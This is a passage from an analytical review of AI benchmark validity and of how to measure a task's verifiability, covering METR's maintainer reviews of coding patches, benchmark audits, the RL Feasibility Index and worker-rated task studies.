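On scikit-learn, the maintainers' score instead rose faster than the automatic one. The estimates for scikit-learn and Sphinx are 33.5 points apart, with a combined standard error of about 12.6, so the projects may really differ. But the Sphinx and pytest results each depend on one maintainer, and the difference could reflect how those two people review code.

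The 68% baseline accounts for the drop from 15.5 to 9.6. Let $a$ be the automatic score's yearly gain and $m$ the maintainers' yearly gain before adjustment. Every human patch had passed the tests, so the adjustment leaves $a$ alone and divides $m$ by 0.68:

$$a - m = 15.5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad a - \frac{m}{0.68} = 9.6$$

These two equations give $m \approx 12.5$ and $a \approx 28$. The adjustment raises the maintainers' gain from 12.5 to about 18.4 points a year, which is still about 9.6 points below $a$.

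The baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its standard error is about 7 points, and METR's standard errors don't include this uncertainty. The rate gap would be about 5 points a year if the true acceptance rate for good human patches were 55%, and about 13 if it were 81%. The level gap would be between 16 and 30 points over that range, so there would be a gap under any reasonable baseline.

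Percentage points may also exaggerate the difference in speed. Between the oldest and newest models, METR's straight line for the tests rises from roughly 35% to 71%, and its line for the maintainers' unadjusted verdicts rises from roughly 13% to 29%, so both scores about doubled. In log-odds, the automatic score gained about 1.5 and the maintainers' score about 1.0, or 1.2 after adjustment. The maintainers' score still rises more slowly by this measure, but the difference is much smaller than 28 points against 12.5.

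The test score would have risen by more points a year than the maintainers' score even if the patches that pass the tests had stayed equally good. On average the maintainers accepted about 39% of the passing patches. If that share had been the same for every model, their score would have risen by $0.39 \times 28 \approx 11$ points a year, slightly less than the actual 12.5. So the gap widened mainly because more patches passed the tests and the maintainers kept rejecting a similar share of them. There is no sign that newer models had got better at passing the tests with code that maintainers wouldn't accept.

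### Two readings of a rate gap

If the 9.6 points are real, and progress in programming means getting better at producing code that a project can use, then about a third of the measured gain of 28 points a year is grader error. Coding's lead over hard-to-check work would be smaller than the leaderboards suggest, unless experts would find the same inflation in the scores for that work. METR compared graders only on bug fixes, which are checkable, so its study estimates the error for checkable work but not for hard-to-check work, and the distortion depends on both.

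A defender of the verifiability thesis could use the same figure as evidence. It is easier to check whether code passes tests than whether colleagues can read and maintain it, so the thesis predicts that models improve faster at passing tests. Comparing these two parts of a programmer's job also avoids many of the confounds in comparing programming to, say, law.

When METR ran the pilot, it was already considering this idea. It wrote in August 2025 that training with verifiable rewards might leave models better at whatever a program can score. It also saw some progress on documentation and code quality, which "could be improving at a similar pace" from a lower starting point. The reasons for rejection in the later study give mixed evidence. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many patches went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality, so the maintainers' acceptance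 rate barely changed. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in code quality.

Both readings need a rate gap that is reliably above zero, and METR itself calls its evidence for one weak.

### Re-analyses and later models

*Are LLMs not getting better?*, an online commentary, drew a much stronger conclusion from the same data, that language models hadn't improved at programming for over a year. It fitted several lines to the maintainers' acceptance rates, leaving out one model at a time and predicting its result from the others. A flat line predicted best, with an average squared error of 0.0100, compared with 0.0129 for a rising one.

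Five data points can't support that conclusion. The flat line's predictions typically miss by about 10 percentage points and the rising line's by about 11, which is a very small difference. A rising line also does badly in this kind of test because, when the oldest model is left out, its score has to be predicted from models with much later dates. Commenters also objected that the sample mixes flagship models with cheaper ones and stops before Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which many programmers considered a big step forward.

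Nobody seems to have repeated METR's study with those models. METR's *Notes*, its list of smaller research updates, had no follow-up by mid-November 2026. Two other studies cover later models, though they use programs instead of maintainers to measure code quality.

Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2026), in *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?*, compared Claude Sonnet 4 with Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek R1 with V3.2, on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 problems. The newer models solved 133 each, against 108 for Sonnet 4 and 79 for R1. For the problems that both models in a pair had solved, Sun and colleagues scanned the code with two tools that detect security and maintenance issues, and found no significant difference in either pair. This fits METR's data, which show more passing patches of about the same quality. But automatic scanners catch only some of what a maintainer would, and with 71 and 56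 shared problems, the comparison could have missed a modest improvement.

In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) examined 18 models, including GPT-6 Astra. They took patches that had passed the tests, undid one block of changes at a time and ran the tests again. If the patch still passed, they counted the block as unneeded. On SWE-bench Verified, the models that solved the most problems wrote about as much unneeded code as the others (rank correlation −0.10). On DeepSWE, which has longer tasks, the models that solved more problems tended to write more unneeded code (−0.59).

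This again suggests that a higher score doesn't mean tidier code. But Goel and colleagues compared models of different strengths, not successive generations, and the tests used to determine which code blocks are needed have the usual gaps in coverage. By that standard, a third of the blocks in human developers' patches were also unneeded. Under a stricter check that included the program's behavior, the share fell to 3%.

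FrontierCode builds maintainers' standards into the benchmark. Maintainers wrote the criteria for each task, and a mixture of tests and language-model judges applies them. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks in June 2026. The benchmark has already changed, which makes it harder to track such scores over time as a substitute for repeated expert reviews. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition's leaderboard has moved to version 2.0, which Epoch lists separately.

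### When graders reject good work

Grading errors can also make AI look worse than it is, as OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro showed. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) describes another overly strict test, a Django one that rejects a valid solution unless the solution's warning message matches wording that isn't in the task description.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* reports a search for such faults in 168 benchmarks. An AI agent read the instructions, set-up and tests for 34,285 tasks, and considered whether most people in a hypothetical group of five, all experienced, could pass the tests after seeing only the instructions. It flagged major issues in 25.7% of them. When the researchers removed flagged tasks, average scores rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks.

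The agent sometimes reports faults that aren't there and misses real ones. Human reviewers checked 56 of its major findings and fully agreed with 73%, or 91% counting partial agreement. The agent independently found 14 of the 21 problems that Terminal-Bench 2's maintainers fixed in their proposed repairs. On SWE-bench Verified, it flagged only 21 of the 500 tasks when it read the task files alone, far fewer than OpenAI's engineers found. It caught more when it could also read records of models' attempts.

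The higher scores are weaker evidence than METR's comparison because they come from a different set of tasks. Removing any group of tasks that models usually fail will raise the average, whether or not the tasks are faulty. The researchers tested whether the agent flagged extra tasks just because models had failed them, and concluded that it didn't. Aggarwal and Hu's experiment with loosened tests, described earlier, comes closer to a fair comparison because it regraded the same fixes.

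False rejections can reduce a model's measured rate of improvement as well as its score. If no model can pass a faulty task, a benchmark with 15% faulty tasks shows only 85% of the real gain. A model that goes from 40% to 80% on the sound tasks will appear to go from 34% to 68%.

This could affect the comparison between kinds of work, because the audit found far more faults in some fields than in others. It flagged major issues in 13.2% of mathematics tasks and 14.1% of coding tasks, but in 38.4% of professional tasks and 41.5% of medical ones. Suppose models gained 20 points on sound tasks in every field and always failed the faulty ones. The measured gain would be 17.4 points in mathematics and 11.7 in medicine, a false gap of nearly 6 points in favour of mathematics, which is easier to grade.

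The real effect is probably smaller, since some of the flagged faults let wrong answers pass and models can get other faulty tasks right by luck. The medical benchmarks also don't represent hard-to-check work as a whole. The researchers audited only benchmarks with a definite way to grade each task, such as an answer key, and left out creative writing because its grading is too subjective.

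## Measuring a task's verifiability without its benchmark

Benchmark builders make tasks easier to check, so researchers testing the verifiability thesis can't simply count bug fixes as checkable because they come with tests, or stories as hard to check because they have no answer key. For example, the first person to read a bug report in SWE-bench didn't have the tests that now grade the fix.

### The task as found and the task as prepared

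A task as found is the job as it reaches someone at work. A task as prepared is a version to which a benchmark builder or AI developer has added an answer key, tests or a marking scheme. For example, a solicitor reviewing a shop lease normally has the lease and the client's instructions. In a prepared version, someone has also listed the clauses that a good review should challenge, so a trainee or a program can check a review against the list.

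A task "as found" includes the checks people created for their own work. Accountants reconcile their books and many software teams write tests, whether or not anyone wants to train a model.

Preparing checkable tasks can take a lot of effort. *VADE* (2026) describes a system that turns professional documents into tasks for AI agents. Its finance run started with 96,524 files and produced 1,000 tasks, about one for every 2.9 candidates. At least 76.7% of the finished tasks needed repairs. Building reference answers, reproducing them independently, and reviewing and repairing the tasks took 34% of the computing cost, while finding tasks and screening them for difficulty took 28%. The system kept a larger share of its legal candidates (372 out of 871), but independent reproduction exposed faults in 16.2% of legal candidates and only 5.9% of finance candidates, so it isn't obvious which field's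 tasks are easier to make checkable.

A prepared check may also cover less than the original job. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) deals with code that a program checks against a written specification. It distinguishes the given specification, $\varphi_{\text{given}}$, from the intended task, $\varphi_{\text{intended}}$, and the checker enforces only the first. If the specification for a sorting program requires the output to be in ascending order but not to contain the original numbers, a program that always returns an empty list would pass.

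Benchmark builders may also choose tasks that suit exact checks. *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026) describes a way to build tasks around planted values, which a program compares with a reference answer, typically to within 0.0001. The method also allows free-form work graded against a list of criteria, but all fifteen tasks in its calibration batch used exact checks.

How much preparation a task gets depends partly on how much developers want to work on it. Suppose customers want legal software, so AI companies pay lawyers to write marking schemes for 10,000 leases. Lease review becomes easier to check and probably improves. A researcher who scored its verifiability afterwards would credit checkability for progress that began with customer demand. Scoring the task as found, before the companies prepared it, avoids this mistake. A defender of the thesis could object that the prepared version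 is what matters, since developers train on tasks that have graders, but that version's score partly reflects how much developers wanted to work on the task.

The definition of verifiability also has to stay fixed, so a study should give each task a score at one date and keep it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) divides work into measurable and non-measurable, and reclassifies a check as execution once it becomes measurable, for example as a unit test. That may suit the paper's model of the economy, but it would make rates of progress awkward to compare. Whenever someone found a way to measure a hard check, that check would leave the non-measurable group, so the group would always look hard to check.

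### Time to check against time to do

The simplest measure divides the time it takes to check a piece of work by the time it takes to do it:

$$r = \frac{t_{\text{check}}}{t_{\text{do}}}$$

*Agentic Game Development as a Verifiable Trajectory Data Engine* (2026) similarly defines a task as automatically verifiable if checking the output takes substantially less effort than generating it. The ratio of checking effort to generating effort is low for sudokus and about 1 for Wei's 900-digit sum. Wei notes that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, which would put the ratio above 1.

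The ratio means little without a stated level of accuracy. Wei points out that engineers need years to write the code for a site like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly check whether it works. A layperson can't tell whether it stores passwords safely, though, and a security review takes much longer. *Sherlock* (2025), which compared ways of checking the steps in AI workflows, found that some checks were no more accurate than others that used fewer resources, and that redundant checks could reduce accuracy by producing conflicting judgements. A fair version of $t_{\text{check}}$ would be the time a competent person needs to catch, say, nine in ten serious errors, although for some tasks no amount of time would be enough.

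Preparation time has to go into the ratio too. If preparing a check takes time $P$ and the result serves $N$ attempts, each of which then takes $c$ to check and $d$ to do, the ratio is

$$r = \frac{P/N + c}{d}$$

Suppose a bug takes 40 minutes to fix, and the tests take an hour to write and a second to run. For a programmer who fixes the bug once, $N=1$ and the ratio of checking time per attempt to fixing time is about 1.5. For a developer who uses the same tests to grade 10,000 training attempts, the ratio is about 0.0006. The task looks more than 2,000 times easier to check, even though the bug and the tests are the same.

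The ratio divides the time to check the work by the time to do it, so longer tasks tend to get lower ratios. If two reports each take an hour to check, but one took five hours to write and the other fifty, the second looks ten times as checkable. In a comparison based on this ratio, an effect of task length could look like an effect of verifiability.

### Agreement among independent experts

A second measure gives several experts the same pieces of work and asks them to score each one without consulting each other. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the pieces of work:

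$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{work}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{work}} + \sigma^2_{\text{marker}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{marker}}$ is the variance from some experts being stricter than others, and $\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}$ is the variance from the remaining disagreement and noise. An ICC of 1 means the experts always give the same score.

This measure adds to the time ratio because people can read an essay quickly and still disagree about it. Expert judgement can be noisy even in a technical field. In METR's study, maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that their projects had already merged.

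The result depends on which pieces of work the experts see. If $\sigma^2_{\text{work}}$ is 100 and the other two terms add up to 100, the ICC is 0.5. If the researcher shows the experts only good essays, $\sigma^2_{\text{work}}$ might fall to 25, and the ICC would fall to 0.2 even though the experts are just as good at marking. For each task, the experts therefore need to see a typical range of work, from poor to excellent.

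The number of experts matters as well. The average of $k$ scores has a reliability of

$$\frac{k \times \text{ICC}}{1 + (k-1) \times \text{ICC}}$$

so four experts can turn an ICC of 0.5 into a reliability of 0.8, at four times the cost. It would be misleading to compare one task's panel average with another task's single expert.

Experts can also agree on a wrong answer. Five doctors trained on the same mistaken textbook would all approve the same bad treatment. A marking scheme can cause a milder form of this problem, because markers who follow it will agree more closely even if it ignores half of what makes the work good.

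### Early verdicts and eventual outcomes

A third measure of verifiability is the correlation between experts' verdicts when the work is finished and what happens later, which shows whether the experts are right. Catalini and colleagues centre their definition on how long it takes for the truth to come out. They contrast a compiler error, which appears in milliseconds, with a venture capital investment, which takes years to succeed or fail.

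*Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026), a study of how jobs divide between producing work and judging it, examined data of this kind from ICLR, a machine-learning conference. It measured how closely reviewers' scores correlated with citations, and found no difference between proof-based and benchmark-based papers in how that correlation had changed. However, citations are a debatable measure of quality, since a weak paper by a famous group may get many of them.

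Luck also limits the correlation. If quality explains a quarter of the variation in outcomes, even a perfect judge of quality will give ratings that correlate with outcomes at only 0.5. A low correlation can mean either that the work is hard to judge or that outcomes are unpredictable.

The early verdict may affect the outcome, too. A start-up that impresses investors gets money, which helps it succeed, so the investors look like better judges than they are. The start-ups they reject may never get a chance to prove them wrong. And for some work, such as the essay on charging drivers to enter a city, no later event will settle how good it was.

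### Four measures, two tasks

The fourth measure, rubric scoring, needs no finished work. A researcher gives people or language models a written description of the task and asks them to score how easy its results are to check, on a scale with defined ends. This is cheap enough to do for thousands of tasks, but it measures what the raters believe about a description. They may picture an easier version of the task, or one with an answer key.

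The table compares two tasks on all four measures. The numbers are invented, but they show how the measures can disagree.

| Measure | Working out an employee's monthly pay | Recommending whether to invest in a start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Time to check ÷ time to do | 8 minutes ÷ 10 minutes = 0.8 | 2 hours ÷ 40 hours = 0.05 |
| Agreement among experts (ICC) | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Correlation of early verdict with outcome | 0.95 | 0.15 |
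| Rubric score, from 1 (hard to check) to 10 (easy) | 9 | 2 |

In two hours, someone can read an investment report that took 40 hours to write and judge whether it is well argued, which gives a time ratio of 0.05. By this measure, the advice looks sixteen times easier to check than the pay, because the quickest way to check the pay is to work it out again. But if checking the advice means waiting five years to see how the start-up does, its ratio rises to about 1,100.

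The other three measures rank the tasks in the opposite order. Reporting all four separately is better than averaging them, which would hide the disagreement. For example, if progress follows the time ratio but not expert agreement, how long checking takes may matter more than how reliable it is.

### The RL Feasibility Index

The broadest attempt at rubric scoring is *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* by Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026). They had a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, score 17,951 tasks in 894 O*NET occupations to find out which jobs AI could learn through reinforcement learning (RL).

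The model first decided whether each task needs substantial physical interaction with the world. Tasks that do, such as washing dishes, failed this gate and got an index of zero, which happened to 43.9% of the tasks with valid scores. For the rest, the model described the task's output and likely obstacles, then scored it from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions:

| Dimension | What a score of 10 means | Average for non-physical tasks |
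|---|---|---|
| Verification method | A program can settle whether the result is right | 5.2 |
| Environment simulability | The setting is already digital and cheap to copy | 5.6 |
| State observability | All the information is available digitally | 5.8 |
| Task variability | Every instance has the same structure | 4.4 |
| Sequential decision depth | The task takes one step | 5.4 |
| Feedback density | Each step gets immediate, specific feedback | 5.9 |
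| Tool accessibility | The work needs only text, code or machine interfaces | 6.6 |
| Output tangibility | The result is a self-contained thing that someone can inspect | 6.6 |

If $\bar S$ is the average of the eight scores, the index is

$$\text{RL index} = \frac{\bar S - 1}{9} \times 100$$

so straight ones give 0 and straight tens give 100. The averages in the table come to about 5.7, which gives an index of 52. An occupation's index is the average over its tasks, weighted by O*NET's ratings of how important each task is. Data entry keyers come top with 76, and payroll and timekeeping clerks get 75. Among the job families, computing and mathematics comes first with 56.

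Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink repeated the scoring with two other models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3. The occupation scores from the three models correlate at 0.965 to 0.971, and the task scores at 0.868 to 0.898. GLM-5.3 gave higher scores, averaging 59.6 for non-physical tasks compared with about 52 for the other two models, but it ranked occupations in nearly the same order.

The physical gate accounts for much of this agreement. About four-fifths of the variation in task scores comes from whether a task passed the gate. If two models agreed on every gate decision and then scored the remaining tasks independently, their task scores would still correlate at about 0.8. That correlation would come from agreeing on which tasks, such as dishwashing, get a zero, so it would be little help in deciding whether legal advice is harder to check than tax returns.

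The same thing happens when the RL index is compared with older measures of how exposed jobs are to AI. Eloundou and colleagues asked in 2024 whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering the quality of the work. Their measure $\alpha$ counts only tasks where a model can do this alone. Their measures $\beta$ and $\gamma$ also count tasks where the model needs extra software, at half weight and full weight respectively. The table gives each measure's correlation with the RL index across occupations.

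| Exposure measure | All tasks | Non-physical tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$, scored by GPT-4 | 0.576 | 0.549 |
| $\beta$, scored by GPT-4 | 0.912 | 0.379 |
| $\gamma$, scored by GPT-4 | 0.888 | 0.005 |
| $\beta$, scored by people | 0.854 | −0.102 |

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink conclude that much of the agreement in the first column comes from physical tasks, and that among other tasks the index captures something different from exposure. That seems right, but the figure of 0.005 needs careful interpretation because 294 of the 847 occupations have the maximum $\gamma$ score on non-physical tasks. A measure that gives a third of occupations the same score can't correlate strongly with differences between them.

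The index's low correlation with exposure is encouraging, because a measure that only reflected what AI can already do would be useless for explaining AI progress. But it doesn't show that the index measures verifiability, since random numbers would also have a correlation near zero.

### Why agreement between models isn't enough

Language models can agree with each other and still be wrong. They learn from much of the same text, and here they also followed the same instructions, so they may share the same mistakes.

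Gan's study shows that agreement between models can be misleading. Two language models scored 500 O*NET task statements for how far the task consists of producing something rather than judging it, and their scores correlated at 0.991. Four people used the same definition to score a different set of 200 statements, and their scores correlated at only 0.522 on average. Two people's scores for the same statement typically differed by 23.8 points out of 100. The samples aren't directly comparable, but the models' near-perfect agreement doesn't indicate how much people disagree.

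Gan's main scores, from Claude Sonnet 4.6, correlated at 0.806 with the four people's average score. Because that average is noisy, even a perfect measure would reach only about 0.89. In each of four tests, the model also predicted the average of three people's scores better than the fourth person did. Language models can therefore be a good guide to what people think on average. But Gan notes that there is no external standard for the right score, and the people might all have been wrong.

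Outside evidence on the RL index could come from observing how people check work or which tasks AI takes over. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink list validation against observed automation as a next step. Successful validation would support using the index as a forecast, but it wouldn't show that verifiability was what made the index predictive.

### What the raters already know

A test of whether verifiability predicts progress needs verifiability ratings that don't depend on knowledge of that progress. A 2026 language model has probably been trained on text about SWE-bench, the scores on it and Wei's law. It may rate bug fixes as easy to check partly because its training data included thousands of pages about bug fixes with automatic tests. It could rate lease reviews lower simply because the data included little about grading them.

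If tasks got higher verifiability scores because they have benchmarks, the measure would include the selection bias it is meant to avoid, and the scores would then appear to predict progress on those benchmarks. Nobody has shown that this happened with the RL index. Computing and mathematics has both the highest index and the most benchmark tasks, but that could also be because code is easy to check.

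The instructions increase this risk by including the claims that RL is a primary driver of progress, that it works best on tasks with verifiable outcomes, and that advances in RL will disproportionately improve AI on tasks that score highly. From these claims and the knowledge that AI is good at coding, the model could infer that coding should score highly. This is harmless in a forecast meant to use all of the model's knowledge, which is what Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink wanted, but it makes a test of the thesis circular.

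The instructions also base scores on methods that exist now or could plausibly exist within five years, including AI judges. They treat subjective tasks as feasible for RL if someone can break them down into verifiable criteria. So the verification score describes how checkable a task could become after preparation, rather than how checkable it already is.

### Separating verification from the other seven scores

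The full index can't be used to test the thesis because it mixes verifiability with possible confounds. Suppose one task scores 9 for verification and averages 5 on the other seven dimensions, while another scores 2 for verification and averages 6 on the rest. Both average 5.5 across all eight dimensions and have an index of 50, even though a program could nearly settle whether the first was done correctly and experts would disagree about the second.

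Several of the other dimensions correspond to rival explanations for progress. Simulability and observability depend on how digital the work is, and decision depth is close to task length. If AI improves faster in occupations with a high index, any of these could be the reason.

The index's total can be a poor measure of how verifiable an occupation's work is. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink use psychotherapy outcomes as their example of contested professional judgement, yet mental health counsellors and marriage therapists rank above the median on the index. This is probably because most of their work isn't physical, whereas many occupations get zeros for a large share of their tasks.

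Using only the verification score is better, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink found that a single underlying factor explains 69% of the variation in the eight scores. Their figures imply that the verification score correlates with this factor at about 0.94. A task that scores well on verification nearly always scores well on most of the other dimensions too, apart from tool accessibility.

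Some of this overlap may be real, since digital work is often easier to check, but some may come from the scoring procedure. The model gives all eight scores in a single reply, after it has already assessed the task, so a high score on one dimension could raise the others. Gan scored execution and AI capability in separate runs with separate instructions so that neither score could influence the other. Scoring verification the same way would show how much of the overlap remains.

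The overlap makes it harder to measure the effect of verifiability. If the other variables in a comparison explain a share $R^2$ of the variation in verification scores, the standard error of its estimated effect grows by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-R^2}}$$

compared with scores that don't overlap at all. With an $R^2$ of 0.8, the standard error is about 2.2 times as large, and a study needs five times as many tasks to make up for it.

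### Related measures of execution, cost and data

Gan's own score covers even more tasks than the RL index, and its name makes it easy to mistake for a measure of verifiability. Gan rated all 19,265 task statements in the November 2021 edition of O*NET on a scale from 0 (pure evaluation, such as auditing or diagnosing) to 100 (pure execution, such as writing, calculating or building).

This score describes what the worker does, not how easily someone else can check the result. Entering a patient's details into a record system scores 95 and composing original background music for an advertisement scores 88, because both are mostly execution. Anyone can check the record against the form, but a client and a composer may disagree about the music. Inspecting welds against a specification scores 12 and choosing which grant proposals to fund scores 5. A second inspector can measure the weld again,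 but nobody can repeat the research grants with different winners to test the choice.

Gan's economic model comes closer to verifiability. It describes the share of a job's outputs that get checked as

$$\phi = \min\left\{1,\; m + (1-m)\,\frac{V}{\kappa G}\right\}$$

where $m$ is the share of checking that machines can do at any scale, $V$ is the available human checking capacity, $\kappa$ is the amount of it that each output uses, and $G$ is the number of outputs. If machines do a fifth of the checking and people can handle half of the rest, the checked share is $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$. If AI then doubles the number of outputs, it falls to 0.4.

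In this model, a task can be checkable because a program can do most of the checking (a high $m$) or because each check takes little human effort (a low $\kappa$). A high $m$ allows a developer to grade millions of attempts, but a low $\kappa$ may be enough for an office. It would be useful to measure both, but Gan's occupation data don't test this part of the model, and the execution score doesn't estimate either number.

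Catalini and colleagues put checking in terms of money. Their cost to verify task $i$ is

$$c_H(i) = w \times \frac{t_{\text{fb}}(i)}{S}$$

where $w$ is the checker's wage, $t_{\text{fb}}$ is the time until the true result appears, and $S$ is the checker's experience. A task is affordable to verify if this cost is below a budget $B$, the most that anyone would pay for the check. For an invented example, take a wage of $100 an hour and an experience of 10. Checking a program that compiles in one second costs about a quarter of a cent, while checking an investment that takes five years to pay off costs about $438,000.

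The long delay counts as a cost even if the investor spends only a few hours on the check, because Catalini and colleagues treat the investor as responsible for any undetected error until the result is known. That is reasonable for deciding whether to use an AI system's output. But experience has no unit, so researchers can't apply the formula to real tasks without inventing a scale. The budget also makes verifiability depend on the stakes. If a contract becomes ten times as valuable, a check that was too expensive may become affordable, even though the contract is no easier to judge.

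For studying AI progress, it would be better to record the waiting time, the working time and the expert's wage separately. A five-year wait may hinder training more than an expensive hour of expert work, and a single dollar figure can't distinguish them.

A model by Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, shows why data supply is such a difficult confound. In the simplest version, where data from one task doesn't help with others, the productivity of AI on task $i$ is

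$$\psi_i = f_i \times D_i^{\,\eta}$$

where $D_i$ is the amount of data on the task and $\eta$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly extra data stops helping. The coefficient $f_i$ covers everything else about how well the task turns data into productivity. Farboodi and colleagues suggest that it could stand for verifiability, but also for how often training gives a reward or for what type of data the task produces.

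Suppose $\eta$ is 0.5. A task with $f=2$ and 100 units of data has a productivity of $2 \times 10 = 20$. So does a task with $f=1$ and 400 units of data, because $1 \times 20 = 20$. Someone who sees only how well AI performs can't tell whether a task is easier to learn from or has four times as much data. Farboodi and colleagues note that differences in $f$ are equivalent to differences in how fast tasks accumulate data.

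Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink cite this model for the claim that verifiability and frequent rewards are the main factors in how well tasks generate useful training data. The original offers verifiability only as one possible reason why tasks differ, and its main conclusions don't depend on that explanation.

### What a usable measure needs

A task's verifiability score has to be made before the progress it is supposed to explain. Using old task descriptions isn't enough, as Gan's capability scores show. The descriptions date from 2021, but Gan used a 2026 model to score what AI could do with them, and so treats the result as a 2026 measure. For future progress, researchers can publish verifiability scores now and not change them later. For past progress, they could use records from before modern language models existed. Exam boards have second markers' scores, software projects have dated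 code reviews, and accounting firms keep records of the corrections their auditors asked for. These could show how long people took to check work and how often they agreed. Such records have gaps too, since organisations tend to keep them for work they already had a way to check.

The raters should also know as little as possible about AI results. A payroll manager can say how long it takes to check a payslip without hearing about AI, and the researcher can ask at the end whether the manager guessed the study's purpose. Keeping this information from a language model is harder. Gan hid the occupation titles, but a model will still connect a description of debugging with software developers. Hiding titles can also make a task ambiguous. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink deliberately reveal them because, to "prepare reports", a statistical assistant formats tables of numbers and a chief sustainability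 officer weighs up qualitative evidence.

One way to detect leaked knowledge is to have both people and models score the same tasks. If models give higher scores than people mainly to tasks that have benchmarks, they are probably drawing on what they have read about those benchmarks. (The people would have to be unfamiliar with them, which rules out most AI researchers.)

To measure a task's verifiability before it has been prepared for a benchmark, researchers need real work and the materials people normally have when checking it. For lease reviews, they would give several solicitors the same set of good and bad reviews without an answer key. They would record how long each solicitor took, how closely the scores agreed, and whether the solicitors missed problems that later led to a dispute. Repeating the exercise with a marking scheme would then show how much of the verifiability came from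 preparation.

Finally, the measure must not simply stand in for difficulty, length, digitisation or data supply. Each of these needs its own number, such as the share of qualified people who succeed, the hours the work takes, the share of the materials that are already in digital form, and the amount of public text or code that shows the task done well. The sample also needs tasks in which these properties don't go together in the usual way. The examples below are guesses that a pilot would have to confirm:

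| Property held roughly constant | Easier to check | Harder to check |
|---|---|---|
| Few people can do it well | Solving a very hard sudoku | Writing a novel that people will read in fifty years |
| It takes weeks | Matching a year of payments to invoices | Writing a five-year business strategy |
| It takes minutes | Converting an invoice to another currency | Choosing a name for a product |
| It is fully digital | Removing duplicate entries from a customer list | Editing a film trailer |
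| Public examples are plentiful | Solving school algebra problems | Writing short stories |

If verifiability speeds up progress, AI should improve faster on the tasks in the middle column than on their counterparts in the right column. Without pairs like these, a sample could consist mostly of short, digital tasks that are easy to check and long, messy ones that aren't, and no statistical adjustment could reliably separate the effect of verifiability from the effects of the other differences.

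Timing experts and collecting several opinions on every O*NET task would be too expensive, but a sample may be enough. Gan's human check used 200 task statements and four people. Researchers could measure checking time and expert agreement on a similar number of tasks with real work to check, then test how well cheap rubric scores predict both. If the scores predict both well, researchers can use them for the thousands of remaining tasks. If not, the 200 measured tasks are still usable, although a sample that small could detect only a fairly large effect of verifiability on progress.

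## Progress on a broad sample of work tasks judged by workers

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) seems to be the largest attempt so far to measure AI progress on tasks not chosen for being easy to grade. The team, from MIT FutureTech, a research group on the economics of computing, studied whether AI abilities arrive suddenly on a few tasks or gradually on many. They started from O*NET's list of what people do at work and had people with experience of each job rate the results, so their data bear on the verifiability thesis even though they weren't testing it. The first version, from March 2026, used about 17,000 ratings. The July version uses over 60,000, covering more than 6,000 tasks and 41 models.

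### From a job description to a mark

GPT-4 screened 18,786 O*NET task statements and kept the 11,768 for which it estimated that a language model would cut a worker's time by at least 10%. GPT-5 then turned each of these into six scenarios of up to about 150 words. It also rejected scenarios that needed more than a written answer, left out necessary information or covered too little of the original task. The tested models answered each scenario in at most 700 words.

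In one scenario, a restaurant's till has failed and a waiter has to write three bills by hand for a party of five. Two of the bills share a $12 plate of calamari that is half price before six o'clock, so each should include $3 for it. One model put $6 on each bill, and the worker who marked the answer noticed the mistake.

The workers were US residents with at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each worker read five models' answers to the same scenario, without being told that AI had written them, and scored each from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see it. A 7 means the answer is "minimally sufficient" without edits, and Mertens and colleagues count 7 or more as a success. The workers also estimated how long the task would take a person.

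On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models succeeded about 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and a little over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The gains were broadly similar across job families. An appendix chart shows some exceptions, but the text doesn't name those families or discuss whether their work is harder to check.

The job families differ more clearly in success rate. In the July version, models succeeded on 55.6% of computing and mathematics tasks and 49.8% of legal ones. In the March version, computing and mathematics had a lower success rate than 16 of the other 21 families, which one might not expect from coding leaderboards.

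Murray's *How will AI automation hit*, an article from MIT's business school, takes the differences in success rates as a sign that AI is advancing at different speeds across occupations. But a success rate at one date doesn't show how fast AI is improving. It also depends on how hard the scenarios are and how strictly the workers judge, and either could differ between law and restaurant work.

### One gain, several speeds

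The same ratings can make progress sound very fast or fairly slow, depending on the measure. According to the July version, the length of task that models can complete at a given success rate doubles every few months. According to Murray, models' failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years.

Mertens and colleagues fit the success rate $p$ with the equation

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \delta R + \beta \log_{10} T$$

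Here $R$ is the model's release date in years and $T$ is the time the task takes a person. The left-hand side is the log-odds of success. The coefficient $\delta$ is the yearly gain in log-odds on tasks of a fixed length. The slope $\beta$ is the change in log-odds when a task gets ten times longer, and it is negative because models tend to do worse on longer tasks.

Doubling a task's length adds $\log_{10} 2$, or about 0.301, to $\log_{10} T$, which lowers the log-odds by $0.301 \times |\beta|$. Newer models make up that loss at a rate of $\delta$ a year. The doubling time in years is therefore

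$$\text{doubling time} = \frac{|\beta| \times \log_{10} 2}{\delta}$$

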